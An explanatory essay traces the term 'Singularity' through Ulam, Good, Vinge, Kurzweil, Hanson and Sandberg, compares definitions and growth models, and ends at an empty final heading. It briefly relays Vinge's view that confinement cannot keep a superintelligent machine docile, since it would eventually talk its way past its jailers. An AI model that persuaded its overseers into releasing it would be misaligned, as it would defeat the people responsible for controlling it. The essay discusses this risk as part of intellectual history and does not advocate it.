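# The Singularity in AI futurism: what the term means, what it assumes and who has a stake in it

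## Where does the term come from?

In writing about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), the Singularity is a supposed turning point at which advanced AI makes technological change too fast or too strange for humans to follow. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s. The futurist Ray Kurzweil then brought it to a much wider public with his own definition, and in 2026 several technology leaders said that the Singularity had begun. Some people use the word to mean the arrival of machines cleverer than any person, while others mean a rate of change or a limit on what anyone can forecast. The word got its present use from four texts published between 1958 and 1993, whose authors also had different events in mind.

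Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, so an AGI could be as good as an ordinary engineer or accountant at most of their work and still fall well short of superintelligence. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build better AI again. Humans may or may not remain involved. Many accounts of the Singularity rely on recursive self-improvement to get from AGI to superintelligence.

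### The word in mathematics and physics

A singularity in mathematics is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or undefined. The usual example is 1/x. When x is 0.1 the result is 10, and when x is a millionth the result is a million. At zero there is no result, because no number multiplied by zero gives 1. The function is defined at every other value of x.

Physicists encountered singularities in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. If enough matter collapses into a small enough space, the equations describe a black hole with infinite density at its centre. Physicists mostly read this as a fault in the theory. They do not expect a classical theory of gravity to be accurate under such conditions, according to the encyclopedia article *Gravitational singularity*, and they think a quantum theory will have to replace it there.

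The event horizon is the boundary around the centre of a black hole from inside which nothing can escape, including light. No physical quantity becomes infinite at the horizon, but it hides the interior, so an outside observer never receives a signal from the singularity. As a metaphor, the singularity suggests a place where known laws break down, while the horizon suggests one where the laws may still hold but nobody outside can see what happens beyond it. Futurists often say "singularity" when they are picturing the horizon. A clearer name would be "prediction horizon", the point beyond which humans cannot foresee events because greater minds shape them.

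### A remark about technology

Histories of the idea usually begin with an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who created much of game theory and did early work on electronic computing. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, wrote the long tribute for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) described in one sentence one of von Neumann's conversations with friends, about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam added that human affairs could not continue in their familiar form past that point.

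The sentence mentions neither thinking machines nor a date, and the only mechanism in it is acceleration. The omission of machines is significant because Ulam knew his friend's work on computers well. A few pages later he describes von Neumann's plans for a theory of automata and his interest in the nervous system, but he doesn't connect either with the singularity. In the neighbouring sentence, von Neumann worries that civilisation may stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". This also points away from AI, because human minds would still choose what to think about. Von Neumann had also written about technology in general for *Fortune* magazine in 1955, in an essay that The Free Press names as "Can We Survive Technology?".

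The word may not have been von Neumann's. Ulam puts the worry about science in quotation marks, as he does with other remarks he remembered verbatim, but not the sentence about the singularity. That sentence is his summary of an undated conversation and does not show which of the two men chose the term. Ulam (1957) also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, in a letter of 30 December, that the first draft of the tribute "was written in haste", though he expected to have time for changes.

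Ulam and von Neumann would both have known "essential singularity" as a technical term. Mathematicians classify singularities by how a function behaves near them. The function 1/x has a mild one at zero, where its size grows steadily towards infinity. The function e^(1/x), with x allowed to be a complex number, has an essential singularity there. However close to zero x is kept, the function still takes every value except zero infinitely often, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The technical sense would suit a remark about a future that defies extrapolation, and Ulam uses another term from the same branch of mathematics on the next page. He compares von Neumann's way of forecasting from history to "analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond the region where it is first known. But "essential" is also an ordinary adjective, and we can't tell from one sentence of reminiscence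 which sense Ulam meant.

### An explosion of intelligence

The argument about machines came from Irving John Good, a British statistician. He gave talks on machine intelligence in Los Angeles in October 1962 and to an engineering society in January 1963, then turned them into a paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good writes in its first sentence that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

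Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. This is an older term for superintelligence, with a slightly stricter meaning, since later definitions include machines that surpass people at nearly all such activities. Good argues that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at it and could design machines better than itself. He concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Whether the conclusion follows depends on assumptions that he does not spell out.

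Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention man need ever make, provided that, in the fuller text that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". organism.earth's page of quotations from the paper stops just before this condition, which makes Good sound more carefree than he was. He also remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

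The passage does not contain the word "singularity", and forecasting was not Good's main subject. Most of the headings in his table of contents concern meaning, recall and assemblies of brain cells, because he thought designers would need to understand the brain better before they could build the machine. He expected it to use vast artificial neural circuitry. He came near the idea of a prediction horizon in two asides. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and asked who he was to guess what principles they would use. He also thought the explosion would change society in an "unimaginable" way. He drew no general conclusion from these remarks about what humans can know. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

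### Vinge puts the two together

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, attached the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, he said he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He then wrote about the idea in a January 1983 column for the popular science magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes both the interview and the column.

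In the column, Vinge predicted that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach "a kind of singularity", as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", after which humans would no longer understand the world. His evidence in the extract comes from science fiction, his own trade. He thought its writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. In a passage from a 1987 book, quoted in LessWrong's *Vinge's Law*, he made the same point by saying that a bright man like Mark Twain could predict television, but a dog never could.

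The physics in Vinge's column is slightly wrong. He wanted an image of something nobody can see into, which fits a black hole's event horizon, but he used the singularity at its centre. Others have since put the singularity in the wrong place. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* carries an account that credits him with comparing the event to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", which is where physics puts the horizon.

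Ten years after the column Vinge gave the idea its fullest statement, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He named four routes:

- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
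- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only one of these is AI in the usual sense. Vinge grouped networks and interfaces as Intelligence Amplification, which he thought would very likely be easier than pure AI because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems. Among the amplification projects he listed, he thought the use of the internet as a combined human and machine tool was moving fastest and might bring on the Singularity before anything else. His lecture notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), added another possibility, very successful systems of many small distributed devices. The common picture today, of a single program that rewrites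 itself in a laboratory, is narrower than what Vinge described.

Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected that, as it approached, automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. He recalled that when he started writing, an idea took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, although he allowed that this impression might just reflect his own imagination fading with age. He thought the event itself would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution and might surprise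 even the researchers who set it off.

Vinge had two reasons for thinking that human models fail after this, and the first was speed. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test everything in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater intelligence would run its experiments faster still and use them to build its successors in even less time. Developments that people had thought were a million years away might then arrive within the next century.

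The other reason, and to my reading of his text the one that carries more weight for him, is a difference in kind.

Vinge called a mind that thinks like a human but much faster "weakly superhuman". Strong superhumanity would require more than speed, and he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He expected strongly superhuman minds to trade thoughts at far higher bandwidth than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit a problem. Ideas about the self, and an ethics that assumes separate and stable persons, would not fit such beings. In 1995 he told *Wired* magazine, in a statement archived by Elon University, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", even though he had already described a fair amount of what lies beyond it.

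This argument doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", and exponential growth, however steep, gives a finite value on every date. He used the word "singularity" for the failure of a theory. In his essay, the Singularity comes when people have to give up their existing models because "a new reality rules". Physicists use the word in a similar way when their equations give an infinite density.

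Vinge wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", though Ulam's sentence does not establish this. He added that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity and expected only a glut of technical riches without it. He thought Good had understood how machine intelligence could run away but had not pursued the worst consequences. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He did not trust confinement to keep it docile, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would eventually talk his way out.

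Vinge accepted that the Singularity might be impossible. He reported a 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines where most participants put hardware equal to the brain ten to forty years away, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed. In that case, the computers of the day might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, he wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design, and no machine would ever wake up. People would probably remember the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Vinge nevertheless argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation gives such an edge in business, war and even art that outlawing it only ensures that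 someone else gets there first.

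## What do different writers mean by the Singularity?

Vinge tied the word to minds greater than our own, but within fifteen years of his essay other people were using it to mean other things. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on the dangers of AI, sorted the discussion into three schools. He gave each school a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim, and their disagreements are over the strong claims.

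Writers in the accelerating change school argue that technology feeds on itself, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. They think most people wrongly expect the next few decades to bring only about as much change as the last few did. The strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which would let forecasters predict with fair precision when a new technology such as AI will arrive. Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this view.

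Yudkowsky calls Vinge's school the Event Horizon, which corresponds to the prediction horizon. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress for the last hundred thousand years, so a technology that improves on human intelligence will make the future different in kind, and weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as clever. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who knew where it would move next would have to play chess as well as it did.

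The intelligence explosion school takes its core claim from Good's argument. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. For example, people with implants that made them smarter would probably use that intelligence to design better implants. Yudkowsky, who counts himself in this school, compares the strong claim to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers on average fewer than one further improvement of similar size, the process dies out. If the average is above one, the process grows, and he expects it to reach superintelligence rapidly, before it meets any physical limit.

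### Kurzweil's law and his dates

Most people who have heard of the Singularity have heard of Kurzweil's version. He is an American inventor who developed a reading machine for the blind and later joined Google, and he bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods, which are used to create the next stage, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, so the growth rate itself grows, which he calls double exponential growth. He applies the law to both living things and machines because he regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution.

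Kurzweil claims that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That total assumes each decade proceeds at the rate reached at its end; a rate that doubles smoothly gives closer to 15,000 years. The difference hardly matters to his argument. A bigger problem is that a "year of progress" has no agreed unit, so nobody can check the total as they could check the price of a computer.

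In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and so deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He expects growth rates to stay finite, so his Singularity is not a mathematical one, but the curve will look vertical to people who have not enhanced their brains. He thinks most humans will go through it by merging with their machines. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, starting with physics and chemistry, and the Singularity begins with the fifth, when human intelligence and technology combine. After the Singularity, he writes, there will be no distinction between human and machine. In the sixth epoch, this combined intelligence spreads out from Earth and fills the universe.

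The critical essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Ray Kurzweil as predicting that AI will be able to do everything any human can do by 2029, and that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. He calls only the second event the Singularity. AGI in 2029 would therefore confirm only his first prediction, and the Singularity would still be sixteen years away on his timeline.

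Kurzweil based his dates mainly on the price of computing. In 2001 he estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about 2023, and the capacity of all human brains together in about 2049. He accepted that hardware alone would not produce human abilities. He expected the software to come mostly from scanning the brain in detail and copying its design, and he thought robots the size of blood cells could do the scanning from inside by 2030.

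Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024 and kept the dates. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said he was sticking with 2045, though Nautilus' review, *Ray Kurzweil still lives in utopia*, reports that the book puts the event some time in the 2040s. He now describes the merger more specifically. In a passage that Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer* quotes, people use brain-computer interfaces to extend the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, with "layers of virtual neurons" in the cloud. He now promises a millionfold gain instead of a billionfold one. According to the publisher's summary, Penguin's *The Singularity is Nearer*, AI becomes superintelligent during the 2030s, which Vinge would have counted as the Singularity, years before people can connect their brains to it.

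In 2001 Kurzweil thought people had enough power of abstraction to make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity. He is more cautious in the introduction to his new book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, as quoted on its official site: "We cannot say with confidence what life will be like after the Singularity."

His description of growth in computing has also changed. In 2001 he stressed that the growth was itself speeding up, with computer power per dollar doubling every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end. In the 2024 interview he described an "absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means a constant growth rate. He said a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations a second in 1939 and 135 billion at the time of the interview. That is about 54 doublings in the 81 years he mentions, or one every eighteen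 months.

The same figures allow a rough check of Kurzweil's 2001 forecast. At 135 billion calculations a second per dollar, $1,000 buys about 1.4 × 10^14 a second, roughly 150 times less than the brain capacity he expected it to buy in 2023. But he was counting the simpler calculations that neural networks use, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper. Adjusted for that, his hardware forecast was nearly right. The adjustment relies on his own estimate, though, and an accurate forecast of computing prices does not establish that his forecast of a merger is right.

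### The quarrel over the charts

Kurzweil supports the wider law with a chart of milestones that runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number by ten. Complex cells appeared two billion years after life began, and the World Wide Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer. The points between these two fall roughly on a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as continual acceleration across all of history.

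The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the early evolutionary milestones arbitrarily. Kurzweil had already replied to this kind of objection in his 2005 book. He plotted fifteen lists of key events from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend with some scatter. He also used the work of the physicist Theodore Modis, who had condensed such lists into 28 clusters of events.

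This answers the charge that Kurzweil invented the pattern, but the people who compiled the lists may all share a bias. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out that we have more information about recent times and that events close to us seem more dramatic. Anyone who lists turning points will tend to crowd them towards the present. Two of the fifteen lists are also Modis's own, so they are not all independent of him. Modis himself rejected Kurzweil's conclusion. By Sandberg's account, he fitted the same kind of data with a curve that levels off, which put the present about halfway through the growth of complexity. After Kurzweil replotted the data to show acceleration, Modis published a critique in which he questioned Kurzweil's method and the independence of the data.

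Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued that the way the chart is drawn would make it point to a singularity "now" in whatever year someone drew it. Suppose a historian in 1900 chose events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years earlier. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line down to 1900 on logarithmic axes. Someone who followed the same rule in the year 1000 would have drawn the same line, ending in 1000. Because the horizontal axis counts back from the present and magnifies recent years, readers can't tell from the chart whether a crisis is approaching or people just remember recent events in more detail.

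Kurzweil's fifteen lists do not overcome this objection, because all their compilers were looking back from about the same date. He also wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable. But an exponential curve has no such point. If the vertical scale is adjusted to fit, the bend appears towards the right-hand side of the graph whether it covers ten years or a hundred.

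Other people have also projected dates from milestones and reached quite different results, several of which Sandberg collects. Gerald Hawkins used five data points to derive a formula for great shifts in human thought that converges on 2053. Laurent Nottale and colleagues found a pattern in economic crises that ends around 2080. D. J. LePoire's curves for progress in physics centre on 1925, which would put that turning point about a century ago.

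Modis's levelling curve is an S-curve, or logistic curve, which describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens as it nears a limit. Rabbits in a new country multiply this way, with growth slowing as they run short of food. The early part of an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so any forecaster who sees only that part may extrapolate past the limit.

Kurzweil agrees that every particular technology follows an S-curve. He predicted in 2001 that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019. But he argues that a new technology takes over each time an old one flattens, and that a series of S-curves can add up to a continuing exponential. Computing had already made four such transitions, from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and then integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional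 circuits to come next. His argument is reasonable for computing, and the record since 2001 has not contradicted it. It is weaker as a law of all technology, because four transitions in one industry do not guarantee a fifth, or a similar series in medicine or transport.

The historian Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, thinks such growth is unsustainable in practice. Kurzweil wrote that the first twenty years' worth of progress after 2000 would take fourteen years and the next only seven. Bess takes him literally, continues the sequence and finds that it soon becomes absurd. The intervals 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on add up to 28 years, so progress would become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil's illustration exaggerates his model, in which the rate of progress doubles every decade. Under that model, the intervals shrink more slowly as the sequence goes on, so progress does not become infinite.

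### A new mode of economic growth

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, accepts that a singularity may be coming but doubts that innovation has been speeding up. His IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, defines a singularity as an overwhelming departure from prior trends, followed by uneven and very rapid change. By that definition, at least two singularities have already happened, the beginnings of farming and of industry.

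Hanson compares how long the economy took to double in each era, using population as a proxy for output in the oldest. It doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, about every 900 years among farmers (some 250 times as fast), and about every 15 years in the industrial era (60 times as fast again). Growth within each era was fairly steady. World output shows little sign of acceleration between 1950 and 2003, despite the new technology of those decades, which fits poorly with Kurzweil's claim of accelerating change.

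Hanson writes that if the next change resembled the last two, the world economy would soon double in somewhere between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks. His published range fits a doubling time of 6.3 years, the figure Sandberg reports from Hanson's earlier work (alongside 224,000 years for hunting and 909 for farming). Either way, the world economy would grow more in a year than it has in the whole industrial era. Hunting lasted nine doublings, farming seven and industry ten so far, which might suggest that another transition is overdue. But two transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and Hanson admits that the older figures are speculative and that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue.

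Hanson's proposed mechanism is a machine that could replace human labour. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so such a machine would affect the whole economy at once. He thought the most likely way to build one was to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer. The first machine might cost many billions of dollars, but the first copy might cost only millions and the millionth perhaps thousands or less. A factory could also produce trained workers far faster than parents and schools can. Hanson says his forecast does not depend on how fast machine intelligence improves, and the machines need not be cleverer than people, so his singularity could occur without superintelligence or an intelligence explosion.

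### Longer lists

Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature, and noted that writers often combine several of them, Vinge included.

| Meaning | What happens | Holders whom Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more technology | Gary Flake |
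| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Superintelligence | Smarter-than-human intelligence appears | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society takes on a new form of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
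| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings bigger payoffs and more instability, then a crisis | Sornette, West |
| Inflexion point | Change stops speeding up and begins to slow down | Extropian FAQ, Modis |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinitely fast at a finite date | Few, if any |

Unlike the others, the inflexion-point definition puts the Singularity at the moment when acceleration ends. It comes from the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists active in the 1990s. Yudkowsky objected that this definition came with no argument, since nothing interesting follows from the fact that change is at its fastest. Some business speakers also use "singularity" for the disruption of a single industry by fast-improving technologies. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* distinguishes this from Kurzweil's Singularity, a simultaneous upheaval in every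 part of life.

A group of researchers tried to clarify the term's conflicting meanings in *Singularity Hypotheses*, an academic volume published by Springer in 2012. On their project blog, *the technological singularity definition* (2016) concedes that these conflicts had led people to doubt whether the term was meaningful, let alone a fit subject for science. The volume includes a chapter by Modis on S-curves as well as contributions from people who expect an intelligence explosion.

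### Why the schools conflict

Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste". For example, someone might extend Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. That contradicts Vinge's strong claim, because the forecaster is trying to outguess minds greater than his own. It also contradicts the strong version of the intelligence explosion, in which progress stops following the old curve as soon as faster minds take over the work.

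Kurzweil makes predictions beyond the point at which Vinge says forecasting fails. He puts human-level AI in 2029, and in 2005 he predicted that by the end of the century the nonbiological part of our intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the unaided human mind.

Kurzweil's defence is that only our *current* minds are too limited to see past the horizon. He argues that as people merge with their technology, they will become clever enough to understand what comes next. But this works only if people keep pace with AI, and on the schedule in his 2024 book they fall behind. Superintelligence comes in the 2030s and the connection to human brains arrives by 2045, so for up to fifteen years much greater minds would be shaping events that unenhanced people could not follow.

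Vinge's side of the dispute also has a weakness, because someone who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will beat him. The chess example shows that a weaker mind can't predict a stronger one's methods, but it leaves open whether the weaker mind can predict some of the results. Yudkowsky's own school relies on that possibility. When he says that an intelligence explosion would produce superintelligence before it hit physical limits, he is predicting what minds smarter than his would achieve.

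The schools also rest on different evidence. Kurzweil and Hanson use long series of historical data, and new data could count against their claims. Sandberg notes that such data probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because both depend on something that has not happened yet. Rejecting Kurzweil's charts is therefore no reason to accept or reject Good's claim about an intelligence explosion.

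### One imaginary world

In one hypothetical case, AI suddenly doubles the pace of science. Researchers decide what to study, AI systems do much of the work, and people check the results. No system is better than the best humans at nearly everything. The pace holds steady for twenty years, so scientists make forty years' worth of discoveries. The pace then drops back.

The early progress in this imaginary world would look familiar to Kurzweil, but the world does not reach his Singularity. On his curve the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the first twenty years produce about 43 years of progress at the starting rate, and this world keeps up for almost all of that time. By the end of the twenty years, however, science on his curve would be moving at four times the starting pace and still accelerating. Kurzweil also expects people to merge with machines, and nobody in this world has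 done so.

Under Vinge's definition the answer is also no, provided that human minds remain the greatest. This is arguable, because one of his routes to the Singularity was networks of computers and their users, and a laboratory of people and AI systems might know more than any single person. But working twice as fast would still fall far short of the difference in kind he had in mind.

It is not an intelligence explosion either. AI presumably speeds up AI research along with the other sciences, but the pace does not keep rising, as it would if each gain made the next one come sooner. Hanson would judge it by economic growth. Even if output sped up as much as science did, it would double about every seven and a half years. That would be a big change to live through, but far smaller than the 60-fold jump in the growth rate that came with industry.

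Two of Sandberg's other definitions do fit these twenty years. Technology has helped people develop technology faster, which loosely counts as self-improving technology. The Extropians' definition, which doesn't involve runaway growth, fits best because the pace of change peaked and then fell. Two people could agree on every fact about the period and still disagree about whether the Singularity had occurred, so whether a company executive is right to announce that it has begun depends partly on the definition.

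### Narrower words

Many writers on AI safety have stopped using the word "singularity". According to Sandberg, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already distinguished accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion in 1998. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom avoided the word because people had used it in too many senses and it had gained associations with technological utopia that were irrelevant to his argument. He wrote instead about superintelligence, the intelligence explosion and the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The Singularity Institute, which had supported Yudkowsky's work, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

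Sandberg observed that the word's mathematical overtones had also led people to assume that the idea involved some quantity becoming infinite, and so to dismiss it as physically impossible. In the Springer volume, Muehlhauser (2012) set aside other claims made under the name and discussed only the intelligence explosion. He defined intelligence as an agent's capacity to achieve its preferences efficiently in many different domains, which avoids treating the human mind as the standard. In a later paper on the economics of the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky likewise distinguished it from the general acceleration of progress that people often call a "Singularity".

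Separate terms let people disagree about one thing at a time. Somebody can think an intelligence explosion likely and still expect a slow takeoff, or expect superintelligence without accepting any of Kurzweil's dates. The terms have since become narrower. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions by what AI has to improve. In a software explosion, better software is enough to keep progress accelerating. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs faster chip production too. Developing new software takes much less time than building a chip factory, so the three would run at different speeds. An AI-technology or full-stack explosion could happen even if the feedback from software alone were too weak.

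## Does the Singularity require growth without limit?

The Singularity does not require growth without limit as Vinge, Kurzweil and Hanson define it, because every quantity in their descriptions stays finite. Infinite progress is only one of Sandberg's nine meanings of the term, though it is the closest to the mathematical meaning. Since 1960, several researchers have written growth equations that reach infinity on a specific date, and similar equations now appear in models of AI progress. People who doubt that growth would ever become infinite can still take such an equation seriously, because it also describes the years before that date, when growth would outpace any exponential.

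### Three kinds of growth from one equation

Modellers often describe a feedback loop with this equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the thing that grows, such as an AI system's capability, dA/dt is its growth rate, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r, called the returns parameter, measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. Doubling A makes growth four times as fast if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as fast if r is 0.5.

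Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sorts the outcomes by the value of r. Below 1, growth is slower than exponential, so A may rise forever but by a smaller percentage each year. At exactly 1, growth is exponential and A doubles at regular intervals. Above 1, growth is hyperbolic, so each doubling comes sooner than the last and A reaches infinity at a finite date. Whether r is above 1 for AI research depends largely on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

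Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year:

| Years elapsed | A when r = 0.5 | A when r = 1 | A when r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 2.07 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

When r is 2, the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that takes three. The solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.5t), where t is the time in years. Like 1/x, it grows without limit as its denominator shrinks to zero, which happens here at t = 2. At t = 3 the formula gives −2, which is meaningless as a capability, so the equation doesn't apply after t = 2.

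The date when the curve reaches infinity depends heavily on r. With the same starting point and k, the curve gets there after 20 years if r is 1.1 and after 200 years if r is 1.01. In the second case, it would look much like an ordinary exponential for a long time.

### A doomsday on a Friday

The most famous equation of this kind concerned people. On 4 November 1960 the journal *Science* carried an article by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois, under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three authors argued that humans might differ because they can communicate. A larger population could cooperate better against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world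 population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero in mid-November 2026. Until then, the population doubles every time half of the remaining years have gone by. In a talk abstract, Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes the underlying equation in a form that makes r about 2, as in the last column of the table.

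The formula fitted two thousand years of population estimates well, with a typical gap of about 7%. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years with the population figures he could have had, and Napoleon to within 30. It worked less well when run backwards, putting the first human being about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe.

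Von Foerster did not believe that the population would become infinite, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960). He used the equation to get attention, and the article ends with his proposal for a "peoplo-stat" that would hold families to just over two children. Demographers were still annoyed. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts one objection, that a population's doubling time could not fall below the nine months it takes for a baby to develop. The equation has no such minimum, so in its last year the population would double after six months, again after three more, and so on.

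The population growth rate began to fall almost at once, but the population did not start to fall behind the formula until around 1993. The rate peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, as International Business Times UK's *End of the World Prediction* reports. The formula gives a rate of only about 1.5% for that year, so the population could run ahead of schedule for years while its growth slowed. A list of follow-ups kept by Umpleby includes a 1987 piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms has the population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the doomsday. By then the formula required growth of about 3% a year, and the real rate was well past its peak.

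Families had fewer children as contraception became easier to get, more women had schooling and jobs, and people moved to cities. For 2024 the formula gives more than 60 billion people, while the United Nations estimate is 8.2 billion. The UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

When 13 November 2026 passed, the formula had already been wrong for about thirty years. The exact day never meant much. The prediction had a margin of five and a half years either way, and *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the formula, reports a reasonably good fit when the date at which the formula goes to infinity is moved to about 2100.

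The failure is good evidence that a curve can match two thousand years of data without being a law. It is weaker evidence against hyperbolic growth in AI, because the population curve broke when parents chose to have fewer children, whereas a company can keep copying AI systems for as long as it can pay for the computers. Some other obstacle might stop the growth of AI, and people who watched only the level of capability could miss the change for a long time, as people who watched only the population total did after 1963.

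### Computers that speed up their own improvement

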